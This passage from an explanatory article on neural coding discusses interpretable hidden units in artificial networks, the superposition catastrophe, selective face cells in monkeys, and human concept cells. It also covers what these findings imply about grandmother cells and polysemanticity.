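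(yⱼ − dⱼ) × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) × yᵢ.

A hidden unit has no desired output, so the training procedure calculates its share of the error from the errors of the units it feeds, weighting each by the strength of the connection. What a hidden unit learns to respond to therefore depends on how its output affects the errors of later units.

After 1,500 passes through the 100 training cases, the network got them all right. Hinton then drew the connections from the inputs for the 24 people to the first six hidden units. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Although the training data did not label generations or branches of the family, another unit encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third encoded their branch.

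Most of the six units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian counterpart, and facts about one family could carry over to the other. The network got all four cases left out of training right in one run and three in another, which started from different random connections. Eight answers are a small sample, but the network could not have produced the correct ones by matching inputs directly to outputs, because the training examples paired each of those people only with other answers.

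None of the six units for people encoded sex, which is surprising because the network had to tell aunts from uncles. Hinton explained that each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six units for relationships only predicted the sex of the answer. He argued that if the task had included "spouse", the network would have been under more pressure to encode the sex of the first person too.

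These units suggest that learned hidden units can be interpretable. But Hinton gives meanings for only three of the six person units and one of the relationship units, and for none in the central layer, where the two kinds of information combine. He had also made the connections easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2 percent after every change, so that only useful ones stayed large. This sometimes led two units to share one role, because two connections at half strength have a smaller sum of squares than one at full strength.

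A unit that was on only for the oldest generation would respond to Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine, Roberto, Maria, Pierro and Francesca. An experimenter who had the names but not the family trees would see nothing that set these eight apart and might well call the unit polysemantic. Hinton avoided arguing about whether the network really understands "old" by describing each unit as a way of dividing the people into two sets. A good division helps to express the regularities of the family trees.

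### Hidden units and cortical neurons

Hinton did not think the brain learns by back-propagation, which runs backwards through every connection and was unlike anything physiologists had observed. A hidden unit may resemble a neuron because both are useful for the same task, so the resemblance doesn't show that they learned in the same way.

Sejnowski (1987), in *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, noted that a cortical neuron rarely responds to only one property and is usually broadly tuned for each property that affects it. He suggested interpreting its firing as the probability that the stimulus lies within a region of a high-dimensional space. He thought this fitted the ideas of Hinton and colleagues about distributed representations.

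One of his examples is a neuron in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex that processes motion. It responded to a bar moving in a particular direction across a background of dots. The response disappeared when the dots moved the same way as the bar and grew stronger when they moved the opposite way. A physiologist who tested the bar on a blank screen would have missed this effect. The neuron's sensitivity to both bar and background makes sense because an animal needs to compare an object's motion with that of its surroundings. Like Hinton's generation unit, the neuron looks simpler once one knows its purpose.

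### Bands of activity

A larger network has too many connections to interpret by eye. In 1995 Berkeley and colleagues introduced a way to plot the activity of hidden units instead. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) describes and uses this method. Each hidden unit gets its own plot, with one point for every input. A point's horizontal position shows how active the unit was for that input. The vertical position is arbitrary and only keeps the points apart.

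The points form a cloud if a unit's activity varies smoothly from input to input, and vertical bands if it takes only a few distinct levels. The experimenter can then check what the inputs in each band have in common. Such plots "reveal interpretable bands", according to the title of the 1995 paper. A unit can have more than two bands, each with its own meaning. Hinton's generation unit would have three, so describing it only by the people who excite it most would leave out the middle generation.

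### When two patterns are active at once

The family-tree network dealt with one question at a time. A different problem arises if a network has to keep several things active together, which Christoph von der Malsburg discussed in 1986 and which researchers call the superposition catastrophe. Suppose that four hidden units represent words, with two units on for each word:

- *cat* turns on units 1 and 2.
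- *dog* turns on units 3 and 4.
- *cup* turns on units 1 and 3.
- *hat* turns on units 2 and 4.

Each of these words is easy to identify on its own. But *cat* and *dog* together turn on all four units, and so do *cup* and *hat*. A later unit therefore receives the same input for either pair. Four units can represent six words using two units each, but the 15 possible pairs of words produce only five different patterns, each shared by three pairs.

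In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) cites an earlier example from Frank Rosenblatt, with one unit each for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". If all four are on, the triangle could be above the square or below it. This is the same ambiguity as in Mollon's example of two cars, and it can arise even with monosemantic units if representing each object takes several of them.

The catastrophe differs from superposition in Olah's sense, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A code can use superposition and still be unambiguous as long as only one object is present.

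If each word has its own unit, the ambiguity disappears. Six words then need six units instead of four, but any set of them can be active together. A University of Bristol example uses the names Monica and Joey, whose units can both be on without confusion. A network that has to hold several words at once might therefore learn selective units, even if nobody designs it to.

### Networks that remember lists

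Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*. Their networks learned highly selective representations, which most connectionists would not have predicted. According to Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, back-propagation doesn't usually produce hidden units for particular words, and critics often used this as an argument against local codes.

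In the experiments Martin describes, a network received a list of one, three, five or seven invented three-letter words, one word at a time. After the last word, it had to turn on the output units for all the words in the list, in any order. Its 200 hidden units were recurrent, meaning they also received their own previous activity, so earlier words could still affect them as later ones arrived. The experimenters called a unit localist if its activity for one word, or for all words containing one letter, differed from its activity for every other word by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

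With a vocabulary of 30 words, networks developed more localist units when the lists were longer and when the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, with lists of seven words, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit of their own. With 300 words, which outnumbered the hidden units, no unit was selective for a word, and units became selective for letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28.

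These networks did not fully overcome the catastrophe. With 300 words, they recalled only about 20 percent of the seven-word lists correctly, although this was one of the conditions with the most letter units. Martin also points out that the experimenters recorded the hidden units only while the network processed single words. A unit that responds to *n* in the first word of a list might respond to a different letter in the fourth. The words were also unusually well suited to selective units, because every *n* was identical, unlike in handwriting, and every word was equally likely to come next, unlike in real sentences.

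### New words

In their 2015 paper, Bowers and colleagues asked whether selective units help or hinder a network in processing words it was not trained on. They changed the task so that the network had to repeat each list in order, one word at a time, by simultaneously turning on the three output units for that word's letters. They trained some networks on lists and others on single words, using either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

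| Training | Performance on new words | Units selective for one letter (difference of at least 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81 percent correct | 0 |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100 percent correct | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | Almost complete failure | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | Nearly as good as on trained words | 14 |

The 30-word vocabulary alone does not explain the failure in the third row, since the network could learn the same words one at a time without failing. Bowers and colleagues propose that this network handled ambiguous blends by guessing the familiar words that fitted them best, which helps with trained words but hinders it with new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit each blend for guessing to work, so the network learns units for separate letters. These units also work for new words because those words are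 made of the same letters.

The list task with 300 words also took much more training, so the selective units could have resulted from the task's difficulty. To test this, the experimenters went back to single words and cut the hidden units from 100 to 10, which raised the training needed from 100,000 trials to 10 million. No unit reached the 0.5 threshold, so neither the shortage of units nor the long training made these networks selective.

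One of the letter units was active only for words containing *k*, which are 100 of the 1,000 possible words. Like the letter units in Roy's model of reading, it was selective for letters but not for words.

### Removing the selective units

Bowers and colleagues then removed 33 units one at a time, using a looser threshold of 0.1, and tested the network on all 1,000 words. Removing a unit selective for a letter rarely affected words without that letter. Overall, the network failed on about a quarter of the words that contained it, a large effect for removing one of 200 units.

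But a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. Two units responded selectively to *i*. When the experimenters removed the more selective one, which had a selectivity score of 0.99, the network still recalled every word containing *i*. When they removed the other, which scored 0.42, it recalled none of them. The network could still recall words containing *x* after losing its only unit selective for *x*, so other units must also have carried information about that letter. Martin concludes that the selective units belonged to distributed representations, whereas Bowers and colleagues think the network learned a mixture of local and distributed codes.

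Four of the 33 units were less active for their letter than for everything else. Removing one that was quiet for *v* made the network fail on 97 percent of the words without a *v*. An experimenter who looked only at this unit's selectivity score might have described it as a unit for *v*, although the network needed it for nearly the whole vocabulary.

### From word lists to the cortex

Many theorists expect selective codes in the hippocampus and distributed codes in the cortex. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that separate codes let the hippocampus learn quickly without disturbing old memories, while overlapping codes let the cortex generalise. Bowers and colleagues reply that the cortex also has to hold several items in memory at once, often including new ones, and that their networks succeeded at this only with selective units. Their evidence that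 selective neurons exist in the cortex comes from recordings, and they offer the networks as a possible explanation for the recorded results.

This explanation assumes that the cortex keeps several items active in the same neurons at the same time. Bowers and colleagues describe models that avoid this, some of which store a list in connection strengths and reactivate one item at a time. The brain might also alternate rapidly between two patterns so that they never blend. If the cortex uses either method, short-term memory doesn't explain why it would have selective neurons.

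Martin cast more direct doubt on the original result when he trained recurrent networks on the 2014 task and found no unit above the 0.5 threshold and no effect of list length. Selective units were more common with a vocabulary of 30 words than with one of 300, the opposite of what the original result would suggest for letters. Networks with a more powerful kind of recurrent unit, which can control what it stores and forgets, recalled 98 percent of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary. They had no letter-selective units, even when Martin counted any gap between a unit's responses to words with a letter and words without it. A network can therefore avoid the superposition catastrophe without selective units.

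Martin could not repeat the original experiment exactly, because networks with the same training settings failed to learn in his software. He suspected that the starting connections mattered. When he gave untrained networks the large random connections used in 2014, one unit already had a score of 0.498 for a single word. Chance might therefore explain some word units in the small vocabulary, but not the letter units in the large one. Martin estimated the probability that the 30 words that most activated a unit would all share a given letter by chance at about 1 in 10⁴¹. The original networks must have learned those units, but it is unclear which of their settings caused this.

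### Related and arbitrary classes

Martin also varied a task that required no memory. He trained networks to name the digit in each picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In some versions he shuffled the labels among two, five or eight of the ten digits, so that pictures with the same label no longer looked alike. He scored each hidden unit by how well its activity separated one class from all the others, with 1 for perfect separation. The average score was 0.50 with the true labels and fell to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.29 with two, five and eight digits shuffled.

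Shuffling the labels also lowered the networks' accuracy on the training pictures from 100 to 60 percent, so part of the drop in selectivity may be due to unfinished learning. But selectivity had already fallen with only two digits shuffled, when accuracy was still 95 percent. When Martin made some digits easier by adding four telltale pixels to each, selectivity rose, though not steadily with the number of digits he changed. These results agree with the spelling network of Hinton and colleagues, where words had random meanings and each unit was used for many words.

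The task can therefore change how many unrelated things a unit responds to, even when the number of units stays the same. The number of items a network holds at once can also have this effect, as in the networks trained on lists and on single words, but only in certain networks, according to Martin's results. A selective neuron in the cortex may help an animal keep several things in mind, but its selectivity alone is not evidence that it does.

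## How many things does a selective neuron in visual cortex respond to?

Charles Gross and his colleagues reported in 1969 and 1972 that some neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond selectively to hands or faces. Konorski had predicted such cells, and for some time they were the strongest evidence for grandmother cells. But a neuron that fires to a face might respond to that face alone, to faces in general, or to faces and several other things that the experimenters did not show the monkey.

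The hand cells were selective for a shape, but Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, note that the cells responded much less when the experimenters turned the hand away from the preferred direction. Gross writes in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that even the most selective face cells usually fired, though more weakly, to a variety of other faces. These cells also differed in which aspects of a face affected them, so Gross suggests that a group of them represents each individual.

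Laboratories found far fewer cells selective for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit and tree branches, than for faces. Gross thinks this is because monkeys need to tell individual faces apart and faces are unusually similar to one another. He thinks that if monkeys had needed to recognise individual bananas, they would probably have cells that respond to bananas in general but somewhat differently to each one. Training can make inferior temporal neurons highly selective for arbitrary objects, so selectivity depends partly on what an animal has to distinguish.

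A face cell would count as polysemantic only if it also responded to something unrelated to faces.

### Simplifying one effective object

Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues in Japan used the reduction method to find out what a neuron in inferior temporal cortex responds to. The experimenter first shows the monkey many objects and picks the one that evokes the strongest response. The experimenter then simplifies the image of that object by removing one property at a time. If the neuron fires as strongly as before, the property was unnecessary. If the response drops, the experimenter puts the property back and tries removing another. The simplest image that still evokes the full response shows the neuron's critical feature.

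For example, suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes a second to a teapot. It still fires 40 when the teapot is grey and has no lid or handle, but only 10 when the spout is gone. The critical feature is a round shape with a bar sticking out. That shape could explain why the neuron also responds to frying pans and tennis rackets. The reduction method can thus reveal a common property in things that seemed unrelated.

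But suppose the same neuron also fires 40 spikes a second to poodles because of their curly fur. Every image in the search is a simplified teapot, so none has curly fur. The experimenter would correctly identify the round shape with a bar but miss the fur. A second search could find the response to fur, but only if the original objects included a poodle or something else with curly fur, and the experimenter thought it worth pursuing.

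### Sixty-eight pictures

An alternative is to show every neuron the same pictures and measure all its responses. *Cortical coding* (Rolls, 2017) describes the data behind the 33 percent figure that Waydo and colleagues cited for monkey temporal cortex. Rolls and Tovee tested 14 inferior temporal neurons with 23 faces and 45 other images. Their index is a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²), where r is the firing rate for each image. It equals 1 minus the index S used for mouse visual cortex, so a low value means that a neuron is selective. A neuron that responded to only one of the 68 images would have a = 1/68, or about 0.015. The neurons averaged 0.65, and none came close to 0.015.

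The average of 0.65 partly reflects the spikes that neurons fire when no picture is present. For example, a neuron might always fire 20 spikes a second, except when one picture in ten raises its rate to 100. Its raw firing rates give a = 28²/1,360, or 0.58, although only one picture in ten affects it. Subtracting the 20 background spikes gives a = 0.1. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted the background rate from their data, the average fell from 0.65 to 0.33.

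One of the 14 neurons fired most strongly to three faces in profile, less to other faces, and little or not at all to most other images. In a separate analysis of 20 faces, its spikes on a single trial provided 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits of information about the three faces that excited it most, but 0.55 bits about a face on average. Identifying one face out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, so identifying even those three faces required other cells as well. Rolls also found that a response well below the neuron's average was informative, because it ruled out the faces that usually excited the cell.

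Rolls considers these results strong evidence against grandmother cells. However, at least ten times as many neurons did not respond to any of the 68 images. Including ten silent neurons for every responsive one would reduce the share of the population active for each image, measured by the same index, from 0.33 to about 0.03. Rolls accepts that a silent neuron might respond to a single stimulus that nobody has found, but says his laboratory never found such a cell in many studies. Still, a set of 68 images could easily leave out the one stimulus that such a cell responds to.

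The choice of pictures also affects the result. The average value of a was 0.77 in a later study with 20 images, compared with 0.65 with 68 images. Young and Yamane, who recorded from 850 units while showing monkeys 27 faces, concluded that the code for faces is sparse. No such index takes account of what the pictures show, so a neuron that responds to three similar faces gets the same score as one that responds equally strongly to a teapot, a motorway bridge and a poodle.

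### Leaving out the selective neurons

Even if some neurons are very selective, the brain may not rely on them. In the early 2000s, Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels tested this with recordings from 219 inferior temporal neurons in monkeys that had learned to sort about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things, including flowers and ferns. Fifty-seven neurons responded only to trees or only to non-trees, but none responded to every picture in its category.

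The experimenters fed the neurons' responses into a Kohonen network, a program that groups similar patterns of activity. In 83 percent of cases, the network correctly identified whether the monkey had seen a tree. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when the experimenters left out the 57 category-specific neurons, but it fell considerably when they left out 49 others that responded to both categories and preferred one.

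Thomas and French explain that each category-specific neuron responded to too few pictures to be much use. Suppose a neuron fires to 15 percent of trees and to nothing else. If half the pictures are trees, a program that guesses "tree" whenever the neuron fires and "non-tree" otherwise is right 57.5 percent of the time. With a less selective neuron, which fires to 70 percent of trees and 40 percent of non-trees, the same program is right 65 percent of the time.

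Thomas and French conclude that highly selective neurons contribute little or nothing to recognition. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the other neurons carried enough information for a computer program to sort the pictures. Leaving a neuron out of an analysis does not silence it in the monkey. The brain areas that control the monkey's choice might receive most of their input from the selective cells, or they might make no use of the 49 neurons that were so useful to the program. To find out, an experimenter would have to silence one group at a time while the monkey sorts pictures. Bowers and colleagues could do the equivalent in their artificial networks, where a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance.

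The categories also provide little evidence about polysemanticity. A neuron that responded only to "non-trees" might have fired for both a flower and a building, which have nothing in common except the category the task put them in.

### Many faces on one axis

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found evidence that a cell that responds to several faces is measuring something they share, rather than detecting one of them poorly. They recorded from face patches, small areas of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex where face cells are concentrated. According to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, they built a "face space" with 50 dimensions and generated 2,000 faces from it. Half of the dimensions described shape, such as the height of the eyes, and half described appearance, such as skin texture.

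Each cell's firing rate depended on a face's position along one axis, or direction, in this space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule as r = c·f + c₀, where r is the firing rate, f is the list of a face's measurements, c is a list of weights that defines the cell's axis, and c₀ is a constant. The term c·f is the sum of the measurements after each is multiplied by its weight.

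For example, suppose a face space has only two dimensions, nose width (x) and eye size (y), both measured in equal steps from the average face. Suppose also that a cell fires at r = 20 + 4x + 3y spikes a second.

| Face | Nose width (x) | Eye size (y) | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wide nose, average eyes | 3 | 0 | 32 |
| Average nose, very large eyes | 0 | 4 | 32 |
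| Extremely wide nose, very small eyes | 6 | −4 | 32 |
| Slightly wide nose, large eyes | 1.5 | 2 | 32 |
| Wide nose, very small eyes | 3 | −4 | 20 |

All the faces that evoke 32 spikes lie on one straight line at right angles to the cell's axis, so moving along the line changes the face without changing the response. An experimenter who tested only the first four faces would find that the cell responds equally to a wide nose, to large eyes, and to a very wide nose with very small eyes, and the cell would look polysemantic. In a space with 50 dimensions, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell, so two equally effective faces can look very different. Chang and Tsao used this to design faces that looked drastically different but evoked identical responses in single cells.

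The fifth face in the table can distinguish the two kinds of neuron. It lies halfway between the wide-nosed face and the large-eyed one, and the cell responds to it just as strongly. A neuron that detected two separate faces would probably respond less to a face halfway between them. Showing a neuron the tilts between two effective bars is the same test, but the test works only if the experimenter knows which dimensions to vary. Once the axis is known, the cell can be described as responding to one thing, a particular mixture of nose width and eye size, even though no language has a word for it.

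In their commentary *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object that physiologists had long known that face cells respond in varying degrees to different faces. They call the idea of one neuron for each face a straw man. Rolls's data support them on this point. But a graded response does not by itself imply an axis, and Chang and Tsao used faces they had designed to test a prediction that earlier work had not made.

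Other experiments suggest that the axes may be simpler than a mixture of 50 measurements. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022), experimenters swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals in photorealistic pictures of monkeys. Neurons in two face patches responded mainly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations. This is compatible with an axis code, because each feature contributes to a weighted sum independently of the others. In the example above, one step of nose width adds four spikes a second whatever the eyes look like.

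### An axis that reverses

A face cell's axis can also change while the monkey is looking at a picture. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described all the images with the same 60 features, taken from an image-recognition network, and calculated each cell's axis separately for faces and for objects. Averaged over the whole response, the two axes were essentially unrelated, although they should be the same if a cell measured one property of everything the monkey saw.

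Shi and colleagues found the reason by dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis roughly matched the object axis, and both pointed towards features that distinguish faces from other objects. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed along the two main dimensions in 62 percent of the cells in one face patch, so these cells then fired more for faces that had less of those features. The cells also became sensitive to finer details that help tell faces apart. Neither change happened when the monkey saw other objects.

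Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a switch from detecting a face to identifying whose it is. The two signals are related, so the cells are not polysemantic in the strict sense. But counting spikes over 500 milliseconds, as Rolls did to calculate the information about 20 faces, combines the two signals and can make a neuron look less specific than it is at any one moment.

### The best and the worst picture

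The search for a second, unrelated stimulus became more practical once researchers could build an accurate computer model of each neuron. An experimenter can show a monkey several thousand pictures in a session but can run more than a million through the model. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) used such models, called digital twins, in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* to study the primary visual cortex (V1) and V4, an area between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex.

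In the version published in November 2026, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) describe recordings from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4. Each session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images. The digital twins combined an image-recognition network with a separate set of learned weights for each neuron. The experimenters kept neurons whose average responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with the model's predictions. They then ranked 1.2 million photographs by the response each model predicted.

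Many neurons responded to two distinct features, one that excited the neuron and one that suppressed it below its normal firing rate. In V4, 168 of the 205 neurons that the experimenters kept had responses of this kind, graded above and below a baseline. The ten photographs that most excited such a neuron looked alike, and so did the ten that most suppressed it.

For example, a neuron might fire 20 spikes a second at rest, 35 in response to a concave curve and 5 in response to green dots. An experimenter who counted only increases above the resting rate, as Waydo and colleagues did with human patients, would call it a curve detector and miss its response to the dots. The neuron responds to both features, but a later cell can tell them apart because they change its firing in opposite directions. If a curve and dots appear together and their effects add up, the neuron fires at its resting rate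 of 20 spikes a second, just as it does when neither is present.

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) confirmed the suppression in live recordings. They used models to choose the best and worst of 500,000 images for each V4 neuron, then showed them to the monkey. For the typical neuron, the best images evoked a stronger response than 98.5 percent of randomly chosen images, and the worst evoked a weaker response than about 94.5 percent. The worst images also reduced firing below its level for a blank grey screen, so they suppressed the neuron rather than merely lacking features that excite it.

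The feature that excites a neuron and the feature that suppresses it seem to be unrelated. Gondur and colleagues compared 219 model neurons and found that two neurons excited by similar images were usually suppressed by different ones. If the suppressing feature were simply the opposite of the exciting one, as horizontal is of vertical, the two neurons should have been suppressed by similar images too. Karantzas and colleagues also saw no consistent relation, but they had not yet measured which colours, shapes or textures were responsible.

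The two features also leave much of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Karantzas and colleagues scored 200,000 images by their similarity to a neuron's best and worst images. On average, a weighted sum of the two scores explained 23 percent of the variation in the graded V4 neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4 percent when they used random images in place of the best and worst ones. The remaining 77 percent cannot be recording noise, because the responses came from the model. Some of it may be due to the crude similarity measure, and some to features that neither the best nor the worst images contain.

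### Could there be a second exciting feature?

These searches are much better than the reduction method at finding unrelated stimuli because they do not start from one object. However, a thorough search requires many images. For one model neuron, Gondur and colleagues found that the best images from a search of a million looked like those from a search of 30 million, but those from smaller searches did not.

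The searches could still miss a second exciting feature. If a neuron fires 40 spikes a second to teapots and 30 to poodles, its ten best photographs may all show teapots. Even if it responded equally to both, the usual check might not reveal it. Karantzas and colleagues tested whether a neuron's ten best images were more similar to one another than to random images. If five showed teapots and five showed poodles, 20 of the 45 possible pairs would match, so the average similarity could still be well above chance. The experimenters also looked at the images, and would probably have noticed such an obvious mixture in the examples they examined. But they had excluded 189 of the 394 V4 neurons because the models predicted their responses poorly, and neurons with several unrelated features may be among the hardest to predict.

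Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short verbal description can characterise a neuron in *Letting the neural code speak*. A language model wrote a description, such as "a round, glossy, eye-like shape", from captions of each neuron's 15 most effective photographs. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the experimenters adjusted their position, size and angle before testing them on the digital twin. For 96.1 percent of V4 neurons, the best of these pictures evoked a stronger predicted response than 95 percent of natural photographs. Random photographs adjusted in the same way reached that level for only 8.8 percent of the neurons. The results for V1 were nearly identical.

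Lad and colleagues see this as evidence that single neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers believed. The result shows that the described feature is enough to excite the neuron, at least in the model, but it doesn't rule out other features that also excite it. Five percent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and the description came from 15 of them. An experimenter could look for a second exciting feature by removing the photographs that fit the description from those 60,000 and checking whether the rest have something else in common.

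## Does a human concept cell stand for only one concept?

Researchers can usually show a person only about 90 pictures in half an hour, far fewer than they can test on a digital twin of a monkey neuron. The recordings come from patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons implant electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips also pick up spikes from neurons in the medial temporal lobe. Some of these neurons respond to one person, place or object in very different photographs, and sometimes to the written or spoken name. Researchers call them concept cells, and they resemble Lettvin's grandmother cells more closely than the face cells of monkeys do.

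### Looking for Jennifer Aniston

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight patients in 21 sessions for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). In earlier recordings they had come across a unit that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and another that responded only to pictures of the Beatles. In this study they searched for such units systematically.

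In a screening session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The experimenters had picked some of them after interviewing the patient. They quickly analysed the recording to find the pictures that excited at least one unit, and then ran a testing session with three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. An average testing session had about 89 pictures and covered 14 people or things, plus single pictures of others. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face, an easy task that required attention.

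Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures on average. The most famous of them, in one patient's left hippocampus, fired in response to all seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It responded very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A photograph of Aniston evoked about five spikes, whereas the cell fired about once every 35 seconds before the pictures appeared.

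A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. The written name looks nothing like a face, so a shared visual feature cannot explain these responses.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured a unit's invariance with a score equal to the probability that a random picture of one person evokes more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that responds no differently to that person scores about 0.5. The Aniston cell scored 1.00 and the Berry cell 0.99. The experimenters called a unit invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 random groups of the same number of pictures. Fifty-one units passed: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals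 and two for food.

Eight of these 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. They included two of the 30 invariant single neurons (7 percent) and six of the 21 multiunits (29 percent), which are clusters that probably contain spikes from several neurons. Some of the double responses therefore probably came from neighbouring cells recorded together. But the Aniston neuron was less selective than its score suggests. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

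Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient believed all the pictures showed the Opera House, so the experimenters counted the two buildings as one. If the patient had told the buildings apart, the experimenters would have counted the same spikes as responses to two things.

Popular accounts made a stronger claim than the paper did. Scientific American ran the headline *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues had written in 2005 that they did not mean to imply this. Some units responded to more than one person, and half an hour is enough to test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. The researchers also thought it suspicious that they had so quickly found pictures that made the units respond.

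### From one picture in a hundred to everything a patient knows

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, the simplest guess is that it would respond to 1 percent of everything the patient recognises. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, the cell would respond to 100 to 300 of them.

One response is weak evidence, however. Waydo and colleagues began by treating every possible sparseness *a*, the share of things that excite a cell, as equally likely. If the cell then responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability of each value of *a* is proportional to

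a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s).

When a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1 percent, but 90 percent of the probability lies between about 0.35 and 4.6 percent. The cell might respond to 35 out of 10,000 things, or to 460.

The cell is also a biased choice, because the experimenters noticed it only because it responded. Waydo and colleagues therefore included the units that stayed silent. Their average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If every unit responds to every picture with probability *a*, a picture leaves all 42 units silent with probability (1 − a)^42. On average, 16.4 of the 88 pictures excited some unit, so

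(1 − a)^42 = 1 − 16.4/88,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.49 percent. One can also count units. On average, 7.9 of the 42 responded to at least one picture, so (1 − a)^88 = 1 − 7.9/42, and *a* comes out at only 0.24 percent. The two answers would agree if all cells were equally selective.

Waydo and colleagues calculated a curve for each of 34 sessions and averaged the curves. The table shows how much the result depends on their choices. The strict threshold is five standard deviations above the baseline, and the looser one is three.

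| Estimate | Share of things that excite a cell | Out of 10,000 | Out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, most likely value | 0.23 percent | 23 | 69 |
| Strict threshold, mean | 0.54 percent | 54 | 162 |
| Strict threshold, mean, without half of the unresponsive units | 0.9 percent | 90 | 270 |
| Looser threshold, mean | 1.2 percent | 120 | 360 |
| Looser threshold, mean, without half of the unresponsive units | 1.8 percent | 180 | 540 |

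They left out half of the unresponsive units in case some have nothing to do with representing objects. Zimmer (2009) reports a lower estimate from Quian Quiroga's group, in which any given image activates about 0.1 percent of neurons and each neuron responds to a few dozen images.

All of these figures are far from one thing per cell. If every cell responded to only one of 10,000 things, the 88 pictures would include that thing 0.88 percent of the time, and a session with 42 units would produce an average of 0.37 responsive units. The experimenters found 21 times as many. Simon Thorpe's chapter *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* makes the same point, calling the hit rate for such cells "too high". The recording team stated its conclusion in the title of a 2008 review, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

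The problem for the strict version of the grandmother cell idea is the number of things that excite each cell. The millions of neurons that respond to each picture don't pose the same problem, because the definition in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* allows many identical copies, and the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove 18,000 of them.

That number depends on some doubtful assumptions. The model treats cells as independent and predicts that 2.2 percent of pictures will excite at least two units, but 4.1 percent did. Waydo and colleagues consider this good agreement, given how much the sessions varied. The excess could also mean that some pictures, perhaps of the patient's favourite people, excite unusually many cells. In that case, one cannot extrapolate from celebrities and relatives to thousands of everyday objects such as doorknobs and ladders.

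Silent neurons are a larger problem for the argument against grandmother cells. Waydo and colleagues note that in the rat hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode, an electrode made of four wires, but experimenters usually identify only one to five units per electrode. If there were 26 neurons in range for each one identified, the 42 units in a session would represent about 1,100 neurons. If these were all grandmother cells that hardly ever fire until the right picture appears, about ten of them would respond to one of the 88 pictures, and the experimenters would detect them because they responded. That is close to the 7.9 responsive units they found. The rat figure is probably too high for single wires in a human brain, but the number of responsive units alone does not rule out grandmother cells of this kind.

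Cells known to respond to two people or things are better evidence, because silent neighbouring cells do not affect it. In the 2005 testing sessions, a cell that responded to one of 14 people or things had 13 chances to respond to another. Two of the 30 invariant single neurons did, a rate of about 0.5 percent per chance. This is close to Waydo and colleagues' mean partly by luck, because it depends on two neurons and the experimenters did not choose the 14 at random. But a strict grandmother cell should never respond to a second person.

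### Responding to a thing and coding for it

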